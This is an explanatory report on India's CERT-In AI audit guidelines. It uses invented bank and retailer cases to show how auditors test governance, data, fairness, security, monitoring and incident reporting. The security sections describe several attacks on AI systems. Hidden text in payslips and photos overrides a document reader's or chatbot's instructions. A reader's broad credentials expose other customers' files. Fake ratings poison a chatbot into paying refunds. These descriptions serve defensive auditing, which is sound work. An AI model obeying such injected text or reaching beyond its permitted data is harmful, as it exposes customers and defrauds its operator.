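The newspaper's punctuation suggests that these are six of the nine domains, which leaves three missing. But CERT-In may have grouped the data subjects differently, so the number missing could also be two or four. The exact names of all nine are not confirmed.

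In explaining its approach, CERT-In says effective assurance needs accountability, governance of data and models, technical testing, continuous monitoring, human oversight, incident response and third-party assurance. The last five do not clearly match any domain on the list. Some are probably among the missing domains, but fewer than five are missing, so CERT-In must have combined some or dealt with them elsewhere.

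The press reports give no questions, tests or pass marks for any domain. Other published methods are more detailed. On 22 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance released audit instructions for customers of AI services, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) for companies that train models, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) for companies that build products on those models. CERT-In is not known to have adopted any of these documents. They concern generative AI, which produces text, images or code, so an auditor would have to adapt them to a model that produces a credit score.

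Auditors can take their standard of proof from CERT-In's 2025 audit policy, which says that evidence must be accurate, relevant and sufficient, and that auditors must attach it to the report. They learn most when different kinds of evidence conflict. Policy documents are evidence of what an organisation intended, and interviews are evidence of what its staff believe happens. Data records show what people did, and tests show what the system does now.

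### An invented example

Suppose a bank screens 10,000 personal loan applications each month with a two-part system. A document reader, built on a language model that the bank rents from a supplier, takes income and employment details from payslips and bank statements. A scoring model, which the bank trained on 400,000 of its own past loans, then estimates the chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay). If the estimate is above 12 per cent, the system recommends rejection, which a loan officer must confirm. The bank, its numbers and the findings below are invented.

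### Governance and accountability

The auditor needs to know who approved the system, who is accountable for its mistakes and who can switch it off. According to JSA's summary, the May 2026 blueprint recommends AI approval policies, structured risk assessments and accountability across departments, so an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence of all three. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the people who manage AI systems do not control the audits of those systems.

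Documents alone are weak evidence, because a bank can write a good policy in an afternoon. Tracing one real decision reveals more. For example, an auditor might ask who set a bank's 12 per cent limit and find that the head of lending thinks it was the data team, the data team thinks it was the risk committee, and the committee's minutes never mention it. The change records might then show that an engineer lowered the limit from 15 per cent in March.

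The finding is that one engineer changed a rule affecting thousands of applicants, and nobody recorded an approval. The new limit may be sensible, but nobody at the bank was responsible for checking it.

### Data lifecycle, quality and privacy

The data lifecycle runs from collection to deletion. The auditor asks where each dataset came from, who has changed it, where the copies are and when the bank deletes them. The Cloud Security Alliance adds a check on where in the cloud the data is stored and whether that location is legal.

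The bank's policy is to delete a customer's file seven years after the customer repays. The auditor picks 50 people whose files should be gone and searches for them everywhere. The main database has none of them, but 38 are still in a copy that the data team made to train the model. Deleting the copy does not remove what the model has already learned from those people, so the bank must also decide whether to retrain it.

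To check data quality, the auditor compares a sample of training records with the original paperwork. Several records give an income of zero for customers who clearly had jobs. The bank's old software stored a blank income field as zero, and staff used to leave the field blank for long-standing customers whose finances they already knew. There are 9,000 such loans, and nearly all of those customers repaid.

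The model has therefore learned to score an income of zero favourably. An applicant who leaves the income field empty gets a better score than one who enters a modest salary. The bank's accuracy tests missed this because they used records with the same fault.

The auditor also checks privacy, including whether the bank may use the data for this purpose and who can see it. The auditor examines consent records, access lists and the columns in the training file. One column contains customers' phone numbers, which the model does not use and its developers have no reason to see, so the auditor records a privacy finding.

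### Model risk management

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that people use for a purpose its developers did not intend. The auditor asks what the model is for, who other than its developers tested it, and what would make the bank withdraw it. The main evidence is the validation report, which records how the model performed on data not used to train it.

The bank's validation report covers only salaried customers. A year ago, the bank began offering the same loans to self-employed people and used the same model to screen them. It has since lent to 1,500 of them. The model's estimates for this group add up to 75 defaults, but 165 have already defaulted. The auditor can find this with a spreadsheet by adding up the model's estimates for each type of customer and comparing each total with the actual number of defaults.

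Retraining on newer loans might correct the estimates. But CERT-In's 2025 policy describes root cause analysis as addressing the source of a problem, not just its symptoms. Here, the source is that the bank could use the model for a new purpose without retesting it. Unless the bank requires retesting before each new use, the same problem could recur with its next loan product.

The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors ask how an organisation keeps its assurance current after it retrains a model or a supplier updates one, and whether it can go back to an earlier version. The auditor could ask the bank to restore last year's scoring model on a test machine, because an untested rollback plan gives little assurance.

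### Bias and fairness

The auditor first needs to know which groups to compare, then whether the model treats them differently, and finally whether the bank can justify the difference. One common measure is the ratio of two pass rates:

Ratio = (share of group A that passes) ÷ (share of group B that passes)

A ratio of 1 means that both groups pass equally often. The bank's records for last month give these figures:

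| Where applicants live | Applications | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve rural districts | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| All other districts | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |

The ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, but this rule of thumb comes from another country and another field. It is unconfirmed whether CERT-In chose a measure or a threshold.

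The ratio shows a gap but not its cause. People in the twelve districts may have lower incomes or more debt, which a lender can fairly consider. To test whether the address itself affects the result, the auditor takes a random sample of 1,000 applications from the twelve districts, changes only the address to one outside them, and runs the applications through the model again. With the original addresses, 400 pass. With the new ones, 140 of the rejected applications pass and 10 of the approved ones fail, so the total rises to 530.

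The address alone therefore accounts for 13 points of the 20-point gap. This is the auditor's finding, and it is much harder to dismiss than the ratio. The other 7 points could come from income and debt, or from details that stand in for the address, such as the branch where the person applied. Changing one field cannot detect such indirect effects.

The bank might reply that borrowers in those districts do default more often. The auditor should check this claim sceptically. If loan officers used to turn down most applicants from the twelve districts, the bank's default rate there may be based on a small and unusual group of borrowers. Even if the rate is real, the bank's board and its regulator must decide whether a careful borrower should be penalised for their neighbours' defaults. The auditor can report the size of the effect and whether anyone approved it.

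The ratio is also limited because the auditor can only compare groups that the bank can identify. The bank knows where its applicants live, but it probably has no record of their caste. Collecting that information for a fairness test would create a new store of very sensitive data, which the privacy domain is supposed to discourage.

### Explainability

A rejected loan applicant will want to know why, and so will the loan officer who has to confirm the rejection. The auditor asks whether the bank can give a reason for each decision and whether that reason is true. People often neglect the second question because a false explanation can sound as convincing as a true one.

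The bank's rejection letters each give one main reason, such as "high existing debt". The auditor tests 100 of them. When the stated reason is debt, the auditor lowers the applicant's debt to a typical level, changes nothing else and runs the application again. The estimated chance of default falls noticeably in 58 cases and hardly changes in the other 42.

Some of the 42 letters may still be correct. Debt might matter only in combination with a short employment history, so changing it alone would do little. The auditor therefore also changes pairs of details, which clears 12 of the letters. For the remaining 30, the stated reason had no visible effect on the result. The developers explain in an interview that the letters come from an older program, which picks the applicant's worst-looking detail from a fixed list without using the model.

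This kind of test suits the scoring model, which works from a few dozen numbers. It is harder to apply to the document reader, a language model that takes in a whole page. Any explanation the reader generated would also need checking, and it might not reflect how the model reached its result. It is more useful for the bank to require a pointer to the line on the payslip that contains the income, so that a person can check it.

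### Testing the system's security

CERT-In named technical testing as part of effective assurance, but it is not confirmed whether security testing is its own domain or part of model risk management. Ordinary tests of servers and passwords still apply, and three further kinds of test matter for AI.

**Adversarial inputs.** An adversarial input is designed to make a model make a mistake. For the scoring model, the auditor writes a short program that takes a rejected application and changes one detail the applicant controls, such as the job title or the length of the loan. The program keeps any change that lowers the estimated risk, then tries another. If calling a driver a "logistics associate" and asking for 37 months instead of 36 turns a rejection into a pass, applicants and loan brokers will eventually discover this.

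To test the document reader, the auditor makes 200 fake payslips that show an income of 40,000 rupees a month and contain a hidden text instruction to record 200,000. A second set is identical but has no hidden text. If the reader records the higher figure only for the first set, the hidden text is the cause. The Cloud Security Alliance wants tests to cover linguistic, coding, token-based and multimodal attacks. Here, that could mean writing the instruction in another language, encoding it, breaking up its words with odd characters, or placing it inside an image.

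Suppose the trick works on 4 payslips out of 200, or 2 per cent. If a fraudster tries ten times and each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18). The auditor should therefore also test what happens after the trick succeeds. The bank could catch most of these cases by comparing the recorded income with the deposits on the applicant's bank statement.

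**Data leakage.** A model can reveal information about the people in its training data. To test the scoring model, the auditor takes 500 past loans that were in the training data and 500 similar ones that were not. Models are often more accurate on examples from their training data, so the auditor uses the accuracy of each estimate to guess which set the loan came from. Random guessing would be right about 500 times in 1,000. Getting 510 right could easily be chance, but 680 would mean that someone who already had a person's details could often work out whether that person had borrowed from the bank.

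Testers can plant a few invented customers, each with a unique account number, in a language model's training data and later try to get the model to repeat the numbers. This requires control of the training, so the bank cannot do it with a rented model. The bank can still submit one applicant's papers and then ask about another's to check whether the document reader mixes up customers.

**Permissions of tools and agents.** The document reader can look up customer files and write to loan applications, which makes it a simple agent. The auditor lists every account and tool it can use and compares the list with what the job needs. The bank has instructed the document reader to open only the current applicant's file. To test this limit, the auditor bypasses the model, logs in to the database with the document reader's credentials and requests a different customer's file. The database returns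 it, as it would for any of the bank's three million customers.

This is the most serious finding in the audit. The instruction to the model was the only barrier, and hidden text in a payslip can sometimes override it. An attacker could have the reader copy a stranger's details into the attacker's own application, then ask the bank for a copy of that application. The fix is to issue credentials that work only for the current applicant's file, which protects other files even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

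For agents, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the organisation approved each tool after a documented risk assessment, and that suppliers have described what their agents can do. It also wants proof that attack exercises led to better filters. An auditor could repeat last year's successful attacks to see whether they still work.

### Human oversight

CERT-In also considered human oversight a necessary subject, although its place among the nine domains is not confirmed. The bank's policy requires a loan officer to review every rejection, and the officers say in interviews that they do.

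The auditor calculates that the two officers who confirm the system's rejections cannot be doing what the policy describes. The system rejects 4,400 applications a month, which over 22 working days comes to 100 a day for each officer. A careful review takes about ten minutes, so each officer would need almost 17 hours a day.

To measure the effect, the auditor arranges with senior management to insert 40 test files in which the reader has dropped a zero from the applicant's income. Each file has the payslip attached, and the error is easy to see, but the officers catch only six. The auditor concludes that the bank relies on a check that rarely works. The bank could hire more officers or have the current ones review only the borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. The second option would be cheaper and probably more realistic given what two officers can do.

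### Suppliers and the AIBOM

CERT-In's phrase "third-party assurance" could mean checks on suppliers, checks by outside auditors, or both. Supplier checks are not new, as Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean* lists vendor risk audits among the audit types in the 2025 policy.

CERT-In added the AIBOM, an inventory of an AI system's components, to its guidance in version 2.0 of its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM* (9 July 2025). The guidelines also cover software and hardware inventories. According to AZB & Partners (2025), an AIBOM discloses the models and their datasets, performance figures, biases and security features. Mondaq's *CERT-In's Expanded BOM Guidelines* also lists the model's architecture, the other components it depends on and the ways people might misuse it.

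According to Mondaq, government bodies, the public sector, essential services and organisations that develop AI or provide AI services are expected to ask for an AIBOM whenever they buy AI. But AZB & Partners described the guidelines as voluntary. It is not confirmed whether the November guidelines make an AIBOM compulsory for an audit.

The supplier of the document reader has given the bank an AIBOM. The auditor treats each entry as a claim to check:

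| Entry in the AIBOM | What the supplier states | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1 | Compare with the version that answers the bank's requests |
| Datasets | Licensed business documents, 2019 to 2025 | Ask for licences and a record of where the documents came from |
| Dependencies | 63 software libraries, with versions | Search for known flaws in each |
| Performance | Reads 97% of payslip fields correctly | Repeat the test on the bank's own payslips |
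| Known biases | Less accurate on handwriting | Compare error rates for typed and handwritten papers |
| Security features | Filter for hidden text | Try the false payslips |
| Misuse risks | Unsuitable for identity checks | Look for any team using it that way |

The first check fails because the supplier moved its customers to version 4.3 in August without updating the AIBOM. All the bank's own tests were therefore run on a model it no longer uses. The auditor then checks whether everything in the system is listed in the AIBOM and finds that it omits a small text-recognition model, which nobody at the bank can trace to whoever trained it.

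An accurate AIBOM is also useful after the audit. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a popular public dataset, a bank can search its AIBOMs and find the affected models within minutes, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies.

The auditor can easily check the entries for the version and the libraries, and the bank can repeat the performance test. The description of the training data is much harder to verify because it comes only from the supplier, and a supplier that had used documents without permission would be unlikely to list them. The auditor can ask for outside evidence, such as the assurance reports and independent records of attack and penetration tests that the Cloud Security Alliance expects from companies that build AI applications. The Alliance's guidelines for customers warn against relying only on a provider's own audits. To look further,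 a bank will need a contractual right to audit, which Narayanan and colleagues include among the terms for suppliers.

### Do fairness and explainability belong in a security audit?

There is a reasonable case that fairness checks don't belong in a security audit. Security is about protecting systems and data from misuse, and no one attacked the loan model to make it prefer some addresses. An expert at breaking into databases may know little about lending or statistics, and time spent on pass rates leaves less for examining the reader's credentials. A shallow fairness check may also be worse than none if the bank advertises the result.

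The objection also has a legal side. The Information Technology Act, as CERT-In summarised it in the 2025 policy, lets the agency issue guidelines on "information security practices" and on cyber incidents. A bank's treatment of rural borrowers fits only a broad reading of that phrase. This matters less while the guidelines are advisory, but a company could raise this objection if CERT-In tried to enforce the fairness domain.

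CERT-In, as quoted by Business Standard, justifies the breadth by saying that neither ethical principles nor ordinary security controls are enough for "AI governance". This only partly answers the objection, because governing AI is a wider task than securing it, and a bank could accept CERT-In's claim and still give the two jobs to different auditors. The agency's list of what assurance requires also supports the domains on data, models and accountability much more directly than it supports fairness and explainability, which it doesn't mention.

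A better defence is that the same tests often serve both purposes. The zero-income error is a fault in the data that anyone who hears about it can use to cheat the bank. Comparing results across groups can reveal an old prejudice or a poisoned dataset, because both make a model treat one set of cases oddly. If the bank can't tell why its model approved a loan, it will struggle to tell whether someone manipulated the model.

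Others in the security field also treat bias and explainability as part of AI security. The Cloud Security Alliance includes explainability tests and bias mitigation in its audit steps for companies that train models. AZB & Partners listed bias and lack of explainability alongside adversarial attacks as risks that an AIBOM helps address. CERT-In's 2025 policy had already included ethical alignment and transparency in its one sentence on AI audits, so the November guidelines extended an existing approach.

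The overlap is only partial, however. The address test found 13 points of unexplained disadvantage, and fixing that would not make the bank harder to attack. The objection that this is not security work is correct for findings like this one. The work still needs doing, and for many private companies CERT-In's audit may be the only time an outsider checks for such problems. Government bodies may have another check, because the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework* from CAG of India, the country's state auditor, has a chapter on auditing AI systems.

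The practical danger is that the audit will be too shallow. If the bank pays for 30 working days and the auditor divides them equally, each of the nine domains gets a little over three days, which is not enough to build 200 false payslips, run them and investigate the failures. A sensible auditor would spend at least a third of the time on security testing, bring in a statistician for the fairness work, and report the two sets of results separately, so that a good fairness score could not offset credentials that give access to three million files.

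## November 2026: monitoring, logs and incident reports between audits

Between audits, the AI audit guidelines require organisations to monitor their AI systems, keep logs for 180 days, make changes traceable and report AI-related security incidents within six hours. Business Standard gave some details of the last three requirements, but reported little about monitoring beyond the fact that CERT-In calls for it. There is no confirmation of what organisations must monitor, how often, or at what point they must act.

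Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service chatbot. Customers ask it about orders, send it photos of damaged goods and request refunds. The chatbot can look up orders and refund up to 2,000 rupees without anyone's approval. The language model runs on a foreign supplier's servers, the order database is in India, and a separate payment company sends the refunds.

### What to monitor

A reasonable monitoring plan for this chatbot would cover five subjects:

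| Subject | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|
| Performance | Check 200 randomly chosen chats a week for wrong answers |
| Drift | Compare the mix of questions with the mix at the last audit |
| Misuse | Count refunds per account and look for instructions hidden in photos |
| Security events | Set alerts for new administrator logins and for requests to see other customers' orders |
| Human overrides | Record each time an employee reverses a refund or corrects an answer |

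The number of errors in a weekly sample varies by chance. If 3 per cent of the chatbot's answers are normally wrong, staff will find about six errors in a typical week. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off by chance about once a year. But if the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only a little over half of weeks, so the retailer might not notice for two or three weeks. A bigger sample would shorten the delay but take more staff time.

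Override figures are easy to misread. If employees reversed 5 per cent of a chatbot's refunds in March and 1 per cent in June, the chatbot may have improved, or the employees may have stopped checking the refunds.

On 20 November, CERT-In advised organisations that their monitoring should also account for automated intrusions and the misuse of trusted business processes. The retailer should therefore monitor the records behind a refund, such as the account that will receive it, as well as the conversation. CERT-In had also seen attackers use several agents at once, which makes an alert much less useful if it goes unread over a weekend.

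The monitoring requirements depend on the risk tier, according to Business Standard, but no schedule for any tier is confirmed. Basing the requirements on how quickly damage could build up would make sense. If the chatbot only gave out opening hours, a monthly check might be enough. Because it can send money, it needs alerts at all hours, someone on call and a cap on total refunds per hour, without which 500 false refunds could cost the retailer a million rupees overnight.

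### Measuring drift

The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure of drift, compares how data is spread across categories at two dates. Lenders have long used it to check credit models. It is not confirmed whether CERT-In names this or any other measure.

PSI = Σ (nᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(nᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is category i's share of the data at the start (the baseline), nᵢ is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all categories. The two parts of each term are both positive when a share rises and both negative when it falls, so their product is never negative, and a rise in one category cannot cancel out a fall in another.

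| Topic of question | At the audit | Now | Term in the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Returns | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Payments | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Instalment plans | 5% | 20% | 0.208 |

The total is about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a large change that needs investigation. The retailer's total is just below the upper threshold, but nearly all of it comes from instalment plans, which the retailer was only trying out at the time of the audit, so the auditor probably tested few questions about them. The retailer can use the PSI to help decide which chats to review first, but not to determine whether the chatbot's answers on instalments are wrong.

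The rule of thumb works badly with small samples. If the retailer sorted 200 recent chats into 20 equally common topics, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.1.

The PSI also misses cases where the questions stay the same but the right answers change. If the retailer cut its returns period from 30 days to 15 and nobody updated the chatbot, customers would ask the same questions and get wrong answers, but the PSI would stay near zero. The weekly check of chats would catch this, as long as the staff doing it knew about the new policy.

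### Changes that call for a new assessment

There is no confirmed list of changes that trigger a new assessment under the guidelines. As Das explained, the 2025 audit policy requires a new audit after a major change but not after a minor one. CERT-In wrote that rule with ordinary software in mind. The Cloud Security Alliance expects customers of AI services to have an independent assessment at least once a year and further ones after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

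A new model version should count as significant because it can alter any answer the chatbot gives. The retailer should repeat the audit's tests on it, including attacks that failed against the old version. New data may need only a narrower check. If the retailer gives the chatbot 300 pages of warranty terms to consult, staff can test it with warranty questions and search the pages for hidden instructions.

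A new use can require an assessment even if the software stays the same. If the retailer starts letting the chatbot recommend child car seats, a wrong answer could injure someone, and the system may belong in a higher risk tier.

Small edits are harder to classify. Suppose a developer adds one sentence to the chatbot's instructions, telling it to be generous with upset customers, and refunds rise by a third. Hiring an auditor for every such edit would be impractical, so the retailer could run 500 test conversations automatically after each change and call the auditor only if the results shift noticeably. Developers tend to tune a system to tests they can see, so the auditor should keep some of the conversations secret.

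The Reserve Bank of India also issued guidance for banks on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, it calls for independent validation of models from outside providers and board-approved frameworks for managing model risk. A bank that uses an outside model would therefore find it hard to rely on the provider's own tests. It is not confirmed whether each upgrade needs a fresh validation.

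### Logs and clocks

CERT-In repeats the 180-day rule from the 2022 Directions and also wants organisations to synchronise clocks across all AI components. Business Standard gave the purpose as "forensic readiness", which means having evidence ready before an investigation needs it. It is not confirmed which components count or what each log must contain. Useful logs for the chatbot would record each message and photo, the model version, the documents consulted, every action taken and the reply.

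An AI system can take several actions within seconds, so even small clock errors can mislead an investigator. Suppose a fraudster sends the chatbot a photo with a hidden instruction to approve a refund. The model server's clock is six seconds fast, and the payment company's is eight seconds slow.

| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The model processes the photo | 14:00:05 | 14:00:11 |
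| The database marks the order as returned | 14:00:09 | 14:00:09 |
| The payment company sends the refund | 14:00:12 | 14:00:04 |

The logs list the three events in reverse order. An investigator who trusted them would think the refund came before the photo, rule out the chatbot as the cause and perhaps question the payment company's staff.

The retailer can record on its own clock when it sends each request and receives the reply, since it can't set its supplier's clock. If it sent the photo at 14:00:04 and got the reply at 14:00:08, the model must have processed the photo between those times, even if the supplier's log shows a different time. The retailer can also give each chat a unique number and pass it to the database and the payment company, so an investigator can match the records even if the times are wrong.

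The 180-day minimum also covers only about half the time between yearly audits, so an auditor who arrives in December may find no logs from before June. The retailer could keep logs for a full year, or have someone review a sample before deleting them. It could also ask for a separate log management audit or forensic readiness assessment, both of which Mondaq lists among the audit types in the 2025 policy. A simple test is to pick a chat from five months ago and ask staff to reconstruct what happened.

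### Making changes traceable

According to Business Standard, companies must keep training data, configurations, prompts and system changes traceable and independently verifiable throughout an AI system's life. This suggests that they must keep some records for much longer than 180 days. If the retailer uses a model for three years, an auditor in the third year may need to know who approved its training data in the first year.

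It is not confirmed which records would satisfy CERT-In, but these would answer most of an auditor's questions:

- **Training data:** the source, licence and date of each dataset, and a record of who changed it.
- **Configurations:** the model version, its settings, its filters and the tools it could use on any given day.
- **Prompts:** every version of the chatbot's standing instructions, with the dates each was in use.
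- **System changes:** who made each change, why, who approved it and which tests the new version passed.

The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of companies that train models to check for evidence of all model changes and past audit results.

A spreadsheet is not enough for independent verification, because the retailer could edit it before the audit. One solution is to include in each log entry a hash of the previous entry, the same kind of code that an audit certificate carries. If someone later edits entry 500, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 501. A dishonest administrator could recalculate all the later hashes, so the retailer should also send the latest hash to its auditor every day. The auditor can then detect changes to older entries without reading them.

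Hashes protect a record only after someone has made it. They can't show that an entry was true or that no entries were left out. An auditor should therefore also compare the records with other evidence, such as the supplier's invoices or staff emails from the day of a change.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so repeating an old chat may not show what happened. The original reply in the log is better evidence.

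### Keeping prompts without exposing customers

It is not confirmed whether CERT-In uses "prompts" to mean only the retailer's standing instructions or also every message from a customer. The standing instructions are a few pages of text with no personal data. If customer messages count too, the retailer would have to keep millions of them, containing names, addresses, complaints about medical products and sometimes card numbers.

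An investigator would want the customers' messages, because a prompt injection attack usually appears in them. But a large archive of private conversations is also attractive to thieves. Narayanan and colleagues note that India's data protection law also requires reports of personal data breaches, so a leak from the archive could create a second incident.

Masking personal details would make the archive less dangerous, but it can destroy evidence. If an attacker put the hostile instruction in the address field, software that blanks out addresses would delete that instruction. Replacing phone numbers with ordinary hashes doesn't hide them well, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a thief could hash them all and look for matches.

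A sensible compromise is to keep a masked copy for staff to use in everyday monitoring and an encrypted original. Two people would have to approve any access to the original, and the retailer would delete it after 180 days unless it was needed for an investigation. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras discussion paper *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) recommends similar protections for a national incident database, including anonymous data, limits on its use and role-based access. It also calls for the database to preserve evidence and its origins, so the same conflict would arise there.

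### Which incidents to report

Organisations must report all AI-related security incidents, according to Business Standard, but CERT-In's definition of one is not confirmed. The word "security" probably leaves out many ordinary failures. These cases show where the line might fall for the chatbot:

- A hidden instruction makes it reveal another customer's address. The retailer should report this, because it is both an attack and a data leak.
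- It invents a refund policy and confuses 50 customers. This is probably a quality problem, unless someone manipulated it.
- Its accuracy falls because customers ask about new products. Drift alone is not a security incident.
- Someone sends 400 hostile messages and the filter blocks them all. This case is unclear. The 2022 Directions cover suspicious activities affecting AI systems, but a public chatbot may receive such messages every day.

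Raju and Ravindran proposed a much broader definition of an AI incident. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to certain harms, including discrimination and damage to property. Under their definition, a loan model that unfairly rejected rural applicants could cause a reportable incident even if nobody had attacked it. They recommended an independent ombudsman to handle such reports because, in October 2025, India had no equivalent of CERT-In for AI incidents. The November guidelines appear to make CERT-In responsible only for incidents that involve security.

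The starting point for the six hours is also unconfirmed in the new guidelines. Under the 2022 Directions, the period begins when an organisation notices an incident or when someone, who may be an auditor, tells it about one. According to AZB & Partners, auditors should immediately report any breach they discover to both the auditee and CERT-In, so CERT-In could learn of a breach even if the auditee doesn't report it.

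Organisations report incidents by emailing CERT-In's official template or contacting its 24-hour helpdesk, as Narayanan and colleagues explain. CERT-In gives the case a tracking number, analyses it and advises on containment and recovery. It may also ask for logs, system records and other forensic data, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide. No special form for AI incidents is confirmed. A useful first report on the chatbot would at least add the model version, the tools it could use and whether the retailer has switched any of them off.

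### One Saturday at the retailer

In this invented incident, attackers use text hidden in photos to make the chatbot look up other customers' orders.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:40 | An automatic alert reports that one account has opened 60 strangers' orders in ten minutes. It goes to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. |
| 11:10 | A customer complains that a caller knew her address and what she had bought. A support worker phones the engineer on call. |
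| 11:30 | The engineer reads the logs and confirms that the chatbot has revealed other people's orders. |
| 11:40 | The engineer saves copies of the logs, instructions and settings, then switches off order lookups and refunds. The chatbot can still answer general questions. |
| 12:30 | A search finds three accounts that used the same trick and 212 affected customers. |
| 13:15 | The retailer asks the model supplier to preserve its own logs and confirm which version was running. |
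| 14:30 | The retailer sends CERT-In its first report. |
| 18:00 | Developers finish new credentials that let the chatbot open only the current customer's orders, and begin testing them. |

The deadline depends on which event counts as noticing the incident. The report is due by 15:40 if the alert counts, by 17:10 if the customer's complaint does, and by 17:30 if the engineer's confirmation does. A cautious retailer would use the earliest deadline, since it would be hard to argue that its own alert did not count because nobody was reading it.

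The first report can be short. In it, the retailer would say that three accounts used hidden text to get order details, that it knows of 212 affected customers, and that it switched off lookups at 11:40. It should also say what it doesn't know, such as whether the attack began before Saturday.

If the engineer had added a line at 11:40 telling the chatbot to ignore text in photos, without first saving the old instructions, the engineer could have erased evidence of how the attack worked.

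The retailer may have to report to others besides CERT-In. Narayanan and colleagues write that organisations notify the Data Protection Board separately, through its website or mobile app. Khaitan & Co warned on Mondaq that overlapping deadlines effectively become a single response window. The retailer would save time by preparing one set of facts for every recipient. If the chatbot were part of a "protected system", a computer system the government has designated as critical, the retailer would generally also need a report on the root cause and the repairs, and in some cases an outside audit to verify them.

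### Faults that emerge slowly

Some attacks do not trigger an alert like the one at 09:40. Suppose the retailer updates the chatbot every month with examples of answers that customers rated highly. Fraudsters open 90 accounts and give top ratings whenever the chatbot pays a refund without asking for a photo. The share of chats that end in a refund rises from 4.0 per cent in June to 4.5, 5.1, 5.8 and then 6.6 per cent in October.

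An alarm set for a monthly rise of a full percentage point in the share would never go off. If it compared each month with June instead, it would go off in August, when the share was 1.1 points higher than in June. The retailer should therefore compare new figures with a fixed baseline, such as the last audit, as well as with the previous month.

Even then, the date of discovery is debatable. An analyst sees the rise in August but blames a batch of faulty kettles. The finance director asks for an explanation in October, and an engineer finds the 90 linked accounts on 12 November. The retailer could reasonably say that it noticed an incident only in November, because until then it knew only about the rise. But if that argument always worked, a company could postpone its deadline by not investigating.

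A written rule for when an incident counts as discovered would help the retailer. For example, discovery could be when a named manager thinks an attack is more likely than not, or 48 hours after an alarm that nobody has explained, whichever comes first. CERT-In would not have to accept this definition, but the rule would at least be evidence of good faith.

The retailer could also report a suspected attack early and correct the report later. Chambers describes CERT-In's handling of incidents as collaborative and non-punitive, which makes a false alarm less risky. But if thousands of companies reported every unexplained change in a chart, CERT-In would struggle to find the real attacks. Raju and Ravindran use a separate category, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. It is not confirmed that CERT-In's guidelines include such a category.

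### When the model runs on a foreign supplier's servers

The retailer depends on its supplier for some of the evidence. If someone breaks into the supplier's servers and copies customers' chats, the supplier will probably find out first. The retailer might not learn of the break-in until weeks later. Its six-hour reporting period would start only then, and it would have to report the incident without being able to examine it.

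A contract can reduce the delay. Narayanan and colleagues say that contracts for outside models should cover subjects such as incident reporting and model updates. The retailer might ask the supplier to report incidents within two hours, keep logs for 180 days and give 30 days' notice of a new model version. Raju and Ravindran also recommend that contracts define each party's responsibilities for each AI system, so that everyone knows in advance who will lead the response.

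A small retailer may have no power to negotiate these terms, but it can still route every request through its own server in India and record each request, the response and the supplier's version label there. These records would have been enough to investigate most of Saturday's attack, though they would not show who had access to the chats inside the supplier's systems. Version labels can also be unreliable, so the retailer should send the same test questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers.

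If the retailer ran an openly available model on its own servers, it would have all the logs and control over updates. It would also have to fix security flaws, maintain spare capacity and have staff who can respond at night. That could easily make security worse for a company whose Saturday alerts went to an unread inbox.

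## November 2026: who may conduct the audit

Organisations normally monitor their own AI systems, but an audit calls for someone more independent. A hospital that uses a model to sort X-rays by urgency, for example, could ask its own IT staff to audit the model, hire any outside specialist, or choose a firm from CERT-In's panel. It is not confirmed which of these options the AI audit guidelines allow at each risk tier.

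Business Standard gives two clues. It connects a system's tier with the independence of the audit, and it quotes CERT-In as saying that effective assurance requires "third-party assurance". At least three rules would be consistent with this:

| Possible rule | Low risk | Moderate risk | High or critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel for every audit | Empanelled firm | Empanelled firm | Empanelled firm |
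| Stricter with each tier | Own staff | Own staff or any outside auditor | Empanelled firm |
| Outsiders, but no panel | Own staff | Own staff | Any outside auditor |

In its earlier documents, CERT-In favoured empanelled auditors. Its May 2026 blueprint, as JSA noted, encouraged organisations to have empanelled firms carry out continuous audits. But hiring an empanelled firm would be an expensive way to check a tool that summarises meetings. If every audit required one, the tier would also have little effect on how independent the auditor must be.

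The graded rule therefore seems the most likely, but CERT-In could also vary independence by requiring everyone to use the panel and only operators of critical systems to change auditors every few years. The phrase "third-party assurance" is also compatible with the loosest rule, because a university laboratory is a third party even if CERT-In has never vetted it.

An organisation can avoid most of this uncertainty by hiring an independent empanelled firm to audit its high-risk and critical systems, as this would satisfy all three rules. Using its own staff to audit a low-risk system would break only the strictest rule. Regulated businesses that must already use empanelled firms for security audits have less choice.

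Small firms probably can't expect an easier rule for dangerous systems, since Hindustan Times reported that the requirements for the top two tiers apply to them in full. In a startup of six people, everyone has usually worked on the product, so even an honest internal audit would not be very independent.

### What independence requires

The November guidelines' definition of independence is unconfirmed. The best guide is CERT-In's 2025 audit policy, which defines an audit as a "systematic and independent assessment". An auditor has a conflict of interest when their personal, financial or organisational interests could affect the work.

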